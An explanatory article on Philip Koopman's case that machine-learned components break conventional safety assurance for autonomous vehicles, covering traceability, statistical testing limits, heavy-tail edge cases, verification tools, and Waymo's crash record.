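# Philip Koopman on why machine learning breaks conventional safety assurance

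## How is safety-critical software normally shown to be safe?

Philip Koopman is a safety engineer and faculty emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University. His field is embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars, pipelines and medical devices. ACM SIGAda's workshop page *HILT 2016* lists his earlier work as a US Navy submarine officer and an industry designer of processors and embedded systems. In Embedded's *514*, a podcast interview of November 2025, he said he began working on embedded systems in about 1980 and on self-driving cars in the mid-1990s, and had stopped counting his design reviews at 200. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Philip Koopman*, he originated UL 4600, a 2020 standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles. His 2025 book *Embodied AI Safety* uses robotaxis as its running example but covers any machine in which AI acts on the physical world. He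 argues that machine learning removes what conventional safety assurance depends on.

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill. As Koopman described it to Embedded, a team building such software first lists what can go wrong, estimates how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, and combines the two into a risk. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the engineering must be. Safety standards divide this scale into grades called integrity levels. ISO 26262, the main international standard for automotive electronics and software, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, running from ASIL A to ASIL D. Analysts assign a level based on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and whether the driver could still bring the car under control. Higher levels require the team to do more, such as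 restricting the programming language to its safer features or measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised.

### One speed limit, from requirement to road

ISO 26262 organizes development in a V model, which pairs each level of requirements and design with a level of testing. For a small electric shuttle on a hospital campus, for example, a requirement to stay within a speed limit of 25 km/h would be paired with a test that the shuttle does so.

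The left arm of the V runs downward from the general to the detailed. At the top, the team writes a product requirement that the shuttle shall not exceed 25 km/h. One level down, they write a more specific requirement for the software, which shall cut motor torque to zero within 100 milliseconds when measured speed passes 24 km/h. The architecture then divides the job among parts, such as a module that measures speed, a limiter, and a module that commands the motor. The detailed design of the limiter specifies what the requirement left open. The limiter will read two wheel sensors, use the higher value, and treat a missing reading as a fault. Engineers write code only at the bottom of the V, perhaps thirty lines of it. At every level, a second engineer reviews the new document against the one above, which is possible because both are written in a form a person can read.

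The right arm of the V covers testing, starting with the smallest parts and working up to the whole system. Unit tests exercise the limiter alone. A tester feeds it 23.9, 24.0 and 24.1 km/h, then simulates a dead sensor, and compares the outputs with the detailed design. Integration tests join the three modules and check them against the architecture. Software tests check the whole program against the software requirements. Finally, the acceptance test checks a real shuttle on a real road against the original sentence about 25 km/h.

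Suppose a shuttle's software has passed every earlier test and cuts torque at 24 km/h, as specified, but the shuttle rolls on to 30 km/h because the road goes downhill. *Traceability*, a set of lecture slides by Koopman (2020), defines verification as showing that "you did something the way you said you'd do it" and validation as showing that the thing you made behaves as it should. The shuttle passes verification but fails validation. Better code will not help, because the mistake is in the software requirement, which should have called for braking.

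Rental scooters have thrown riders by stopping suddenly at speed. Koopman speculated to Embedded that this could happen if the software brakes hard when it classifies the rider as not having paid, and nobody wrote a requirement limiting how hard a moving scooter may brake. If the requirement is missing, nobody tests for it, so a scooter can be dangerous even when its code has no defects.

Traceability connects the stages of the V through documented links from each requirement to its design, its code, and the test that checks it. Every item has a tag, so an auditor can trace the speed limit to thirty lines of code and a set of test results, or trace a line of code back to its purpose. Even simple checks of these links find problems. Koopman lists requirements that nobody tests, tests that match no requirement, and "gold plating", meaning functions that nobody asked for. When the shuttle team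 adds braking, the links show which modules and tests the change affects. Teams also trace each hazard to a requirement, then to a mitigation, and then to evidence that the mitigation works.

### What a passed test is evidence of

In his 2017 keynote abstract, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman argues that software safety standards emphasize the development process because it is usually impossible to test for long enough to establish very high dependability. Testing, on the right arm of the V, then "validates process execution rather than directly validating dependability". Much of his later argument depends on this distinction.

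A few hundred tests of the shuttle's limiter cover a tiny share of the situations it will meet. If they all pass, that is decent evidence that the people who wrote the requirements, the design and the code understood one another. If one fails on something a reviewer should have caught, there is a problem with the reviews as well as the code, and the reviews may have missed other bugs too. Fixing the one bug and rerunning the tests doesn't address that problem. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) criticises this cycle of "test-fail-patch-test", which amounts to a bug hunt. Koopman was still making the point ten years later, when he told a trade magazine just after a conference talk that there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*).

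### A billion hours

To work out how long testing would take, Koopman and Wagner start with a target failure rate. They assume a fleet of a million cars, each driven for one hour a day, and allow one catastrophic computer failure across the fleet every 1,000 days. The fleet drives a million hours a day, so the target is one failure per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Civil aviation uses the same number. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini call it probably the most frequently quoted dependability requirement, but note that the aviation figure excludes software faults.

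A billion hours of test driving without a failure would not show that a car meets a target of one failure per billion hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), so a car that only just missed the target would still pass a billion-hour test about 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5%, for 95% confidence, requires λt of about 3, or three billion failure-free hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the general rule that supporting a failure rate below 10⁻ˣ per hour takes 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%. The table below applies the 95% rule to Koopman and Wagner's fleet and to the four integrity levels of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard on which ISO 26262 is based.

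| Target | Failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed (95%) | Time for 100 vehicles running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Level 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| Level 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Level 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 340 years |
| Fleet of a million cars | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

As Ladkin explains, IEC 61508 applies these rates to complete safety functions and their random failures, not to software. The standard treats a software failure as systematic, meaning that it results from someone's mistake.

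Even the hours in the table count only if future use presents the same mix of inputs as the test did and somebody detects and records every failure. Ladkin describes a developer who had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

Koopman and Wagner used a result that two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, published in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take an expected 1.1 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. They also ruled out two alternatives to such long tests. One is to keep testing and fixing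 the software, and to extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the fitted trend required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions and let them vote, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

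Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how a period of failure-free operation should change an observer's beliefs about a system. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the system and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving another thousand. To be confident of very high dependability after a feasible test, the observer has to be nearly that confident before the test begins.

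The development process is supposed to supply that prior confidence, but the 1993 paper raises a problem for this conventional view too. By the same kind of reasoning, a method that has succeeded on all n of its projects has an (n + 1) / (n + 2) chance of succeeding on the next. Ten successes in a row give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far higher than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good process by itself supports only modest claims. So nobody has shown by measurement that following the V model achieves 10⁻⁹ either. The V model does produce documents that let competent people check that each step follows from the last, which is valuable even though it doesn't quantify the risk.

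A reasonable objection to this arithmetic is that a large fleet accumulates hours quickly. Derek Jones raised it in December 2025 on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread preserved by Chambers (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He was responding to a later calculation from the research organisation RAND, by which 100 test cars would need about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Jones called the figure silly and said that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and Koopman and Wagner's fleet would similarly log three billion hours in a little over eight years. But those hours would be on public roads, with the public as test subjects. Strigini replied that judging a vehicle already in mass use is a different problem from deciding whether to allow mass use, which regulators have to do before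 the record exists. He also accepted Koopman's point, which weakens both sides' arguments, that the calculation assumes the system and its surroundings stay the same, when normally they change. Strigini still thinks the calculation is worth doing, because a claim that fails even under such generous assumptions is very doubtful.

### How a trained model comes about

To build a machine learning model that recognises pedestrians, developers collect many images and label the people in them, rather than writing down what a pedestrian looks like. The model is a fixed mathematical structure with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program shows it an image, measures how far its output is from the label, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. To check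 the result, developers run the model on held-out data, which are labelled images they kept out of training, and count the mistakes. The score estimates how the model will do on new images from the same source, and the same statistics apply as for the test drives. By Ladkin's rule, 3,000 images without a mistake support an error rate below one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. Koopman told Embedded that 99% is great for machine learning, with "six more nines to go" where lives depend on it. In many self-driving systems, such a model is one of several stages, and separate software plans a path and controls the car. An end-to-end model does the whole job, from sensor data to driving actions, with no separately specified stages in between. PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a similar shift across robotics, from pipelines of distinct modules to single large models that take an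 instruction such as "unload the truck" and produce the movements.

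## Why does Koopman say machine learning breaks this process?

An auditor can't trace a trained pedestrian detector the way one traces the shuttle's speed limit, because it has no sentence defining a pedestrian, no design that follows from that sentence, and no code that follows from the design. In their 2016 paper, Koopman and Wagner argue that the training data act as the requirements instead, because the labelled images are the only record of what the detector should do. The rules the model learns in training act as the design.

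Neither substitute is much use in a review. A reviewer can look through a million images without noticing what is missing, and can't read the learned rules, which are millions of numbers. People can read the ordinary code, but it only does the arithmetic. With different parameters, the same program would detect traffic cones. According to *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), a model behaves as a specification learned from data, so a system can go wrong even when its code is correct.

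Koopman's example is a pedestrian detector whose training images include few or no wheelchair users. Suppose they make up one pedestrian in 5,000. The detector may still find them if it has learned to rely on heads and shoulders, or miss them all if it has learned to rely on legs, and no document shows which it has learned. Testing on held-out images doesn't help much, because they come from the same collection. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians would include about two wheelchair users, and missing both would lower the score by only 0.02 percentage points. Koopman and Wagner warn that people's sense of what is "almost the same" does not necessarily predict how a model will respond, so a system that can spot other pedestrians may miss one in a wheelchair, even though most people would expect it not to.

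Training also removes some of the people who would have questioned a bad requirement. Koopman made this point in a LinkedIn post about a 2023 story that a military drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation, which the US Air Force denied running. He wrote that good engineers push back on requirements that are ambiguous or likely to have bad results, and that automating the design through training "takes away that check and balance". An engineer writing the rental scooter's braking code might well have asked how hard it may brake at full speed, but a training program can adjust the parameters without anyone asking. People still make decisions around the training. Someone labelling images, for example, may ask whether a person on a mobility scooter counts as a pedestrian, but the answer doesn't settle what the car should do.

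### Right answers for the wrong reasons

During training, a model can learn to rely on any pattern that lowers its error, even one unrelated to the object. In the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A related problem is overfitting, in which a model learns quirks specific to its training images. Testing on held-out images usually exposes overfitting, because those quirks don't recur and the score drops. But this test won't reveal that the model relies on snow if the bears in the held-out images are also standing in snow.

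If people could read the learned rules, a reviewer would strike out the one about snow. Koopman and Wagner called this readability "legibility", and in 2016 they described the rules as commonly inscrutable. Their slides show pairs of photographs that look identical to a person, but the network recognised a car or a bus in only one of each pair.

That description of legibility is now somewhat out of date, because the National Academies committee describes tools that show which regions of an image led to a prediction, and others that look for the training examples behind it. An engineer could use them to discover the model's reliance on snow. The committee compares these tools to debuggers, which are useful but labour-intensive, and lists scalable explanation methods as a research gap. An engineer can read the thirty lines of the shuttle's limiter and learn what it will do at any speed, but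 these tools explain one prediction at a time, so the engineer still has to guess about the next photograph.

### Testing the same thing twice

If the shuttle's limiter fails at 24.1 km/h, a tester can repeat the test, fix the code and confirm the fix. Koopman and Wagner point out that tests of self-driving systems often can't be repeated this way. Their example is a path planner that generates candidate paths at random and picks the one with the best score. Engineers may be able to keep the random numbers the same in a unit test, but the behaviour of the whole vehicle depends on small differences in its starting conditions, and it can take considerable effort to "trick" a robot into repeating what it did.

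In a 2025 podcast interview, the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman again listed identical behaviour on every run among the assumptions that machine learning breaks. However, a model's parameters can stay fixed after training, and the same image then produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences. The randomness in the 2016 example comes from the planner, which need not use machine learning. Behaviour can still vary between runs because a camera on a moving car hardly ever records the same image twice, and a tiny difference may be enough to change the output.

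A few of the other problems Koopman lists come from removing the driver. Koopman and Wagner asked whether full autonomy would need a new, worse grade on ISO 26262's scale for how well a driver could regain control. Koopman also said in the podcast that older standards assume a person will decide when it is too dark or icy to operate.

Retraining creates a more serious problem, and this one does come from machine learning. When developers add 500 pictures of wheelchair users to the training data, the training program may change every parameter, and developers have no trace links like the shuttle's to identify which behaviours will change. Koopman and Wagner conclude that even a small change to the training data calls for full revalidation. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that training also involves chance, so each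 run produces a different model. Developers can easily rerun a stored set of test images, but road testing is much harder to repeat, and strictly speaking all the failure-free hours are evidence only about the old model.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Testing checks one input at a time. For some networks, engineers can instead prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Suppose an artificial neuron computes 2a − b and outputs zero if the result is negative. If a is between 0.4 and 0.5 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, the output must be between 0.6 and 0.9. Many neural-network verifiers repeat this kind of calculation layer by layer to find a range that contains every possible output of the network. The property holds if the whole range is acceptable. Otherwise, the calculated range may be wider than the network's actual range of outputs, so the verifier splits the inputs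 into smaller regions and tries again, and the number of regions can grow exponentially.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between such tools. Each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets no points if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. One benchmark contains small networks, with 13,000 parameters and five inputs, that give steering advice to keep aircraft from colliding. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide to the company's 2026 software, shows engineers how to verify all of that benchmark's properties.

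Engineers can write properties for the aircraft networks because the inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A camera supplies only pixels, and the National Academies committee asks how anyone would specify that there is a car in an image. Verifiers mostly avoid this question by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled and trying to prove that the network will give the same label after any sufficiently small change to the pixels. If the picture shows a pedestrian, a successful proof covers that picture and nearly identical ones, but not pictures of other pedestrians.

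One of the contest's benchmarks partly avoids this problem. Its proposers connected a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead to another that generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. The property can then refer to distance by requiring the estimate to stay close to the distance requested. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and the generator is itself a trained model. Paterson and colleagues describe a more modest method for fog, which proves that no fog below a certain density will change the label of a given test image. This method also depends on how well the mathematical model of fog matches real fog.

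Network size is a separate obstacle to verification. For the contest's vision-transformer benchmark, the proposers cut a standard image-recognition design down to fewer than 80,000 parameters. The two resulting networks label only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Another benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks change only a single pixel. The National Academies committee judges that verification methods are orders of magnitude behind current perception models.

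### Writing the requirements anyway

Safety researchers at the University of York think engineers can write requirements for a trained model and trace them. Their method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages, from the system's safety requirements to the model's deployment. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

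The next stage turns these into requirements that a model developer can test. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score that combines missed objects, false alarms and errors of position. It must keep that score across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These requirements lead to requirements for the data, which must, for instance, show signs found on UK roads and include every viable combination of conditions. The images in the worked example came from Germany, so someone has to remove the signs that don't apply in the UK. Heavy rain was scarce, so the developers added synthetic images. Any reviewer could check these decisions, but the six conditions make 1,728 combinations before anyone removes the impossible ones.

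Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give more numerical detail in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. They trace one hazard, a car drifting out of its highway lane, down to the model that detects lane markings.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Never misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row |
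| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
| Data set | Left to future work |

Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Every number in the model row has a written justification, but the one for accuracy depends heavily on a single modelling choice. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors come in runs, with each wrong frame making the next more likely. They calculate that at most 2.7% of frames may be wrong if the chance of error grows by 5% with each frame and the chance of 143 errors in a row has to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But on those assumptions the chance of error passes 100% a little over halfway through the run, which is impossible. Capping it at 100% raises the limit to about 24%, so the required accuracy could be 0.97 without the cap or 0.76 with it. The researchers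 chose 0.889, citing other safeguards in the design and results from offline validation.

The position requirement also contains a mistake. The study sets the mean squared error below "0.66 m" to match the limit in the perception row, but squared errors are measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, which is over the limit.

A second engineer could catch these mistakes in review, which is the main benefit Koopman attributes to written requirements. So the study supports the York position, though its numbers need more work. Shahbeigi and colleagues also concede to Koopman that some inputs will make a model fail every time, and that probabilities alone can't deal with such failures. If validation finds even one reproducible failure, they would send the team back through the safety process.

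In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published a similar specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. It builds on ISO 26262 and covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, manage its data and argue that the result is safe enough. No such document existed when Koopman and Wagner wrote their paper. A carmaker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 still has to work out for itself which conditions its data must cover.

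### One level up

Koopman and Wagner anticipated this approach in 2016 and argued that requirements for collecting data only move the problem up one level. Instead of having to know that the training data are complete, the team has to know that the list of data requirements is complete. If nobody thought to collect pictures of wheelchair users, perhaps nobody will think to write a requirement for them either.

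This argument is correct about completeness, but it also applies to conventional software, as the scooter example shows. A written list is still better than an unexamined pile of images, because a reviewer who knows something about disability can read it and ask about wheelchairs. Writing one may also improve on common practice. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, committee member Thomas Dietterich explains that developers often get training data as a side effect of ordinary business, in settings unrelated to where the system will operate.

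The reply is stronger when combined with the point about legibility. If the scooter's requirements omit a braking limit, its code still contains an instruction to brake, which a reviewer may notice and question. But a reviewer is unlikely to discover from a detector's parameters how it handles wheelchair users if the data requirements omit them. Meeting a data requirement doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. A team could collect 5,000 pictures of wheelchair users, trace them to a written requirement, and end up with a detector that responds to the hospital corridors in the background. AMLAS and the York study restore the trace from a hazard down to the data, and from test results back up to the hazard. They can't restore the step in between, where a conventional reviewer would check that the design meets the requirement, so the team has to rely on testing for that step.

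The National Academies committee accepts Koopman's premise. It describes the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. It concludes that the V model has to change but doesn't propose abandoning it. On the left arm of the V, engineers would catalogue driving scenarios and specify, for each one, how much data to collect, how varied the data must be and how accurate the model must be. For verification, a separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own data. The committee finds that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that fixing this will take a new engineering discipline.

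The committee reaches a conclusion about completeness similar to Koopman and Wagner's in 2016. The training data need to vary in every way that will matter on the road, and the committee finds that nobody can check this before deployment. It suggests having several teams write the requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that they are valid. That should catch one team's oversights, but all the teams could forget wheelchair users. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often share failures.

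## Can more data and harder testing close the gap?

Even if nobody can list everything the training data should contain, developers can try to collect so much that very little is missing. To argue that the car is safe, they then have to show that the data cover every kind of situation that matters and that the model behaves acceptably in all of them. A high test score is evidence only for the second claim. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman imagines a car driving around the same simulated block a billion times, with the same weather and the same objects. A perfect record would prove very little, because the car would not have faced the variety of situations it would meet in a billion miles on real roads. He describes a test car that had trouble with kangaroos in Australia because its method of estimating distance assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground,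 a problem that a simulator without kangaroos would not have revealed.

In 2016, Koopman and Wagner used black swans to make this point about induction, or learning from examples. A European who had seen 10,000 swans, all white, had excellent evidence that the next European swan would be white, but no evidence about swans in Australia, where many are black. Seeing another 10,000 European swans would not have helped. Similarly, extra driving data support a claim about coverage only if they come from the places and conditions in which the car will drive.

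### Damp roads and hand-held stop signs

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman draws training data about road conditions as dots on a chart, with one cluster for dry days and another for wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the clusters, and the model may treat it as completely dry or completely wet. A frozen or flooded road falls far outside both, so the model has no basis for a response. Once developers know about either gap, they can collect data to fill it. Oil on a dry road is harder to plan for. It can happen on any of the dry days the data are meant to represent, but so rarely that even a large dataset may not include it.

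A data set can also miss combinations of familiar things. Any good data set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The main visible difference is whether the pole stands in the ground. School buses also have stop signs, which drivers must obey when they are extended and ignore when they are folded back. Twenty details like these, each either present or absent, can combine in more than a million ways.

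Koopman now calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, however common it is in the world. High-visibility vests, for example, are an edge case for a car whose training routes avoided roadworks. This is more useful to an engineer than calling an event "rare", because an event's frequency doesn't show whether the car has learned to handle it. But Koopman also says that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by the car is by definition an edge case. Under that definition, no driving mistake can count as evidence against his view. It also puts a detector trained without any pictures of wheelchairs in the same category as one that was trained on 5,000 of them and learned to recognise hospital corridors instead. More pictures of wheelchairs would probably help the first detector, but the second needs different ones, such as wheelchairs on streets.

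### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Koopman's main argument against relying on data collection is a calculation in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), his slides for a NASA workshop. It compares two hypothetical self-driving systems that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, on average. One system can meet 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000, with all kinds equally likely within each system. Developers test each system for a billion miles and fix every problem they find.

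| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Times each kind appears, on average | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds that the test reveals | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than a million | 1.01 million |

Before the fixes, the two systems have the same failure rate. Both teams of developers fix every kind of surprise they have seen, but the second system barely improves because 99% of the kinds it could meet haven't appeared yet. Halving its failure rate would require finding half of the kinds, which would take about 69 billion test miles. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning that each kind of event is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that their combined risk stays large.

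Koopman chose these hypothetical numbers to show what a heavy tail would do, and his slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Real surprises also vary in likelihood. Suppose 100 common kinds cause 90% of them and 100,000 rare kinds cause the rest. A billion test miles would then reveal nearly all the common kinds. Fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from one million miles to about ten million, but further testing would achieve little.

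A company can make the tail lighter by keeping its cars out of snow, or off roads where it has little data. The tail also gets lighter when a fix covers more than the case that prompted it. If a car learns to brake for any large object in its lane, it doesn't need separate training for sofas, mattresses and cows. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. His calculation assumes that every kind of unusual situation needs its own fix, which is pessimistic for a model that generalises well. It also makes the optimistic assumption that every fix works.

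Developers can learn something about their own tail by counting how often surprises repeat. In the 100-kind system, almost every kind of surprise in the test log would have appeared several times. In the other, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, takes the share of these one-off surprises as the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, which here is 99%. Koopman's 2020 post proposes a similar measure, tracking how often new edge cases turn up, separately for perception and planning. He warns that a million miles without a new one shows only that finding more has become expensive, not that the developers have found them all.

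### Sending a robot bad numbers

Testers can create surprises deliberately rather than wait for them. Koopman's group at Carnegie Mellon built a tool called ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing of Autonomy Architectures), which changes the messages that pass between parts of a vehicle or robot. It might replace an ordinary speed with a negative number, infinity, or "not a number", the value a computer produces for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Meanwhile, a monitor reads the messages and checks invariants, conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit.

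A natural check for the hospital shuttle would be to reject any speed command greater than 25 km/h. A command of minus 50 passes because it is less than 25. "Not a number" also passes, because a computer treats any greater-than comparison with it as false. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, including Koopman, report in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021) that both values caused violations in several systems. They also found a drone platform that checked its speed in two directions separately. A shuttle with that fault could break its limit by travelling at 20 km/h east and 20 km/h north at once, which combine to about 28 km/h north-east.

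The group tested more than 25 systems over ten years. Testers usually look for software crashes, but many of the faults made the machine do something dangerous while the software kept running normally. In one unmanned ground vehicle, invariant checks were the only way to find 22 of the 27 bugs. In another case, the testers reported that a robot could hit itself with its arm. The developers didn't fix the fault, and the robot later damaged its gripper beyond repair. Among the mature systems, only the ground vehicle had a concrete safety specification from its developers, so the testers had to work out what "safe" meant for the others from manuals and normal behaviour.

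Most of these faults are in ordinary code, and a programmer can fix them with a better check, but perception failures are harder to fix. Koopman's 2018 slides describe experiments that tested a neural network on degraded camera images. Blur, poor focus and haze all caused significant trouble, even when a person could still see what was in the picture. Other failures depended on context, such as missing a person standing next to a light pole or in front of a dark vehicle. Koopman's 2026 essay describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained in rain or construction zones, where people often wear yellow.

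These results are old and don't show how often a current robotaxi would miss a road worker. The 2025 verification contest provides more recent evidence about robustness, but that evidence is narrow because the contest's image tasks mostly involved very small changes to particular pictures.

Newer models may pass all the old tests and still have faults. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black explain this with the "pesticide paradox": when developers debug a system until it passes a set of tests, it is free only of the bugs that those tests can find. A detector that now works in haze may still miss yellow raincoats, and haze tests won't reveal that fault. Tests can prove that a fault exists, but they cover only the inputs that the testers thought of.

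### Retraining for school buses

School buses are common, and US drivers have to stop when one extends its stop sign to let children cross. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report that a school district tried to help Waymo, the robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses, but the effort failed.

Koopman sees this as a second problem with collecting more data, separate from the endless supply of edge cases. The developers knew exactly what was wrong and could get examples of it, but training still failed to correct the behaviour. He speculates that end-to-end models are part of the reason. They make sophisticated driving possible with less engineering at the start, but once a model has learned a bad behaviour, finding the data to correct it can be arduous. In a system with separate stages, engineers can check whether the detector missed the bus's stop sign or the planner failed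 to respond to it, but an end-to-end model has no separate detector and planner to check.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, as Koopman says. From one failed fix, we can't rule out simpler explanations, such as too few examples, or examples that differed from the streets where the cars later encountered buses. The case is still evidence against the heavy-tail calculation's assumption that developers can fix every problem they find.

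### The crash record

The strongest objection to Koopman's argument is that large driverless fleets already report far fewer crashes than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company compares its record with police-reported crashes in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
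|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. It also raises the human figure for injuries to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but Waymo points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

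An outside study supports the same conclusion. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, although some of their mileage data came from Waymo. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

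This is good evidence that the tail is not heavy enough to keep Waymo's injury rate above that of human drivers, at least on these streets and with remote assistants helping in uncertain situations. Nobody could have known this from the training data alone. Koopman has four main replies, some stronger than others.

In December 2025 he wrote to the System Safety mailing list that every software update, which he guessed might be weekly, potentially invalidates earlier experience. Waymo answers that researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, that recent miles make up a growing share of its total, and that it evaluates each release before using it. The pooled record shows that Waymo's process for producing releases has worked well on average, but not that the latest release is as good as the others. At Waymo's current rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have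 about three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, it would take a few weeks to distinguish the increase from chance. Detecting a doubling in serious injuries would take many months because they are so rare.

Changing conditions are a better reason for doubt. Waymo says none of the cities in its comparison has appreciable snowfall, but in July 2026 it announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver. Snow there would be far from the clusters on Koopman's chart, like the frozen road, unless the company has collected enough winter data elsewhere. Fleet size matters too. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase to turn new quirks into problems. Some of these problems will affect many cars at once, as a flood or a wildfire would, but the usual error margins assume that crashes happen independently.

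Koopman also told the mailing list that the human crash rate varies greatly and is hard to pin down, which gives companies an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. Two of the published results support him. Waymo's figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the insurance institute's study found the smallest reduction in crashes there, at 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. The studies count different crashes over different periods, but the reversal is still a reason not to put much weight on a single percentage.

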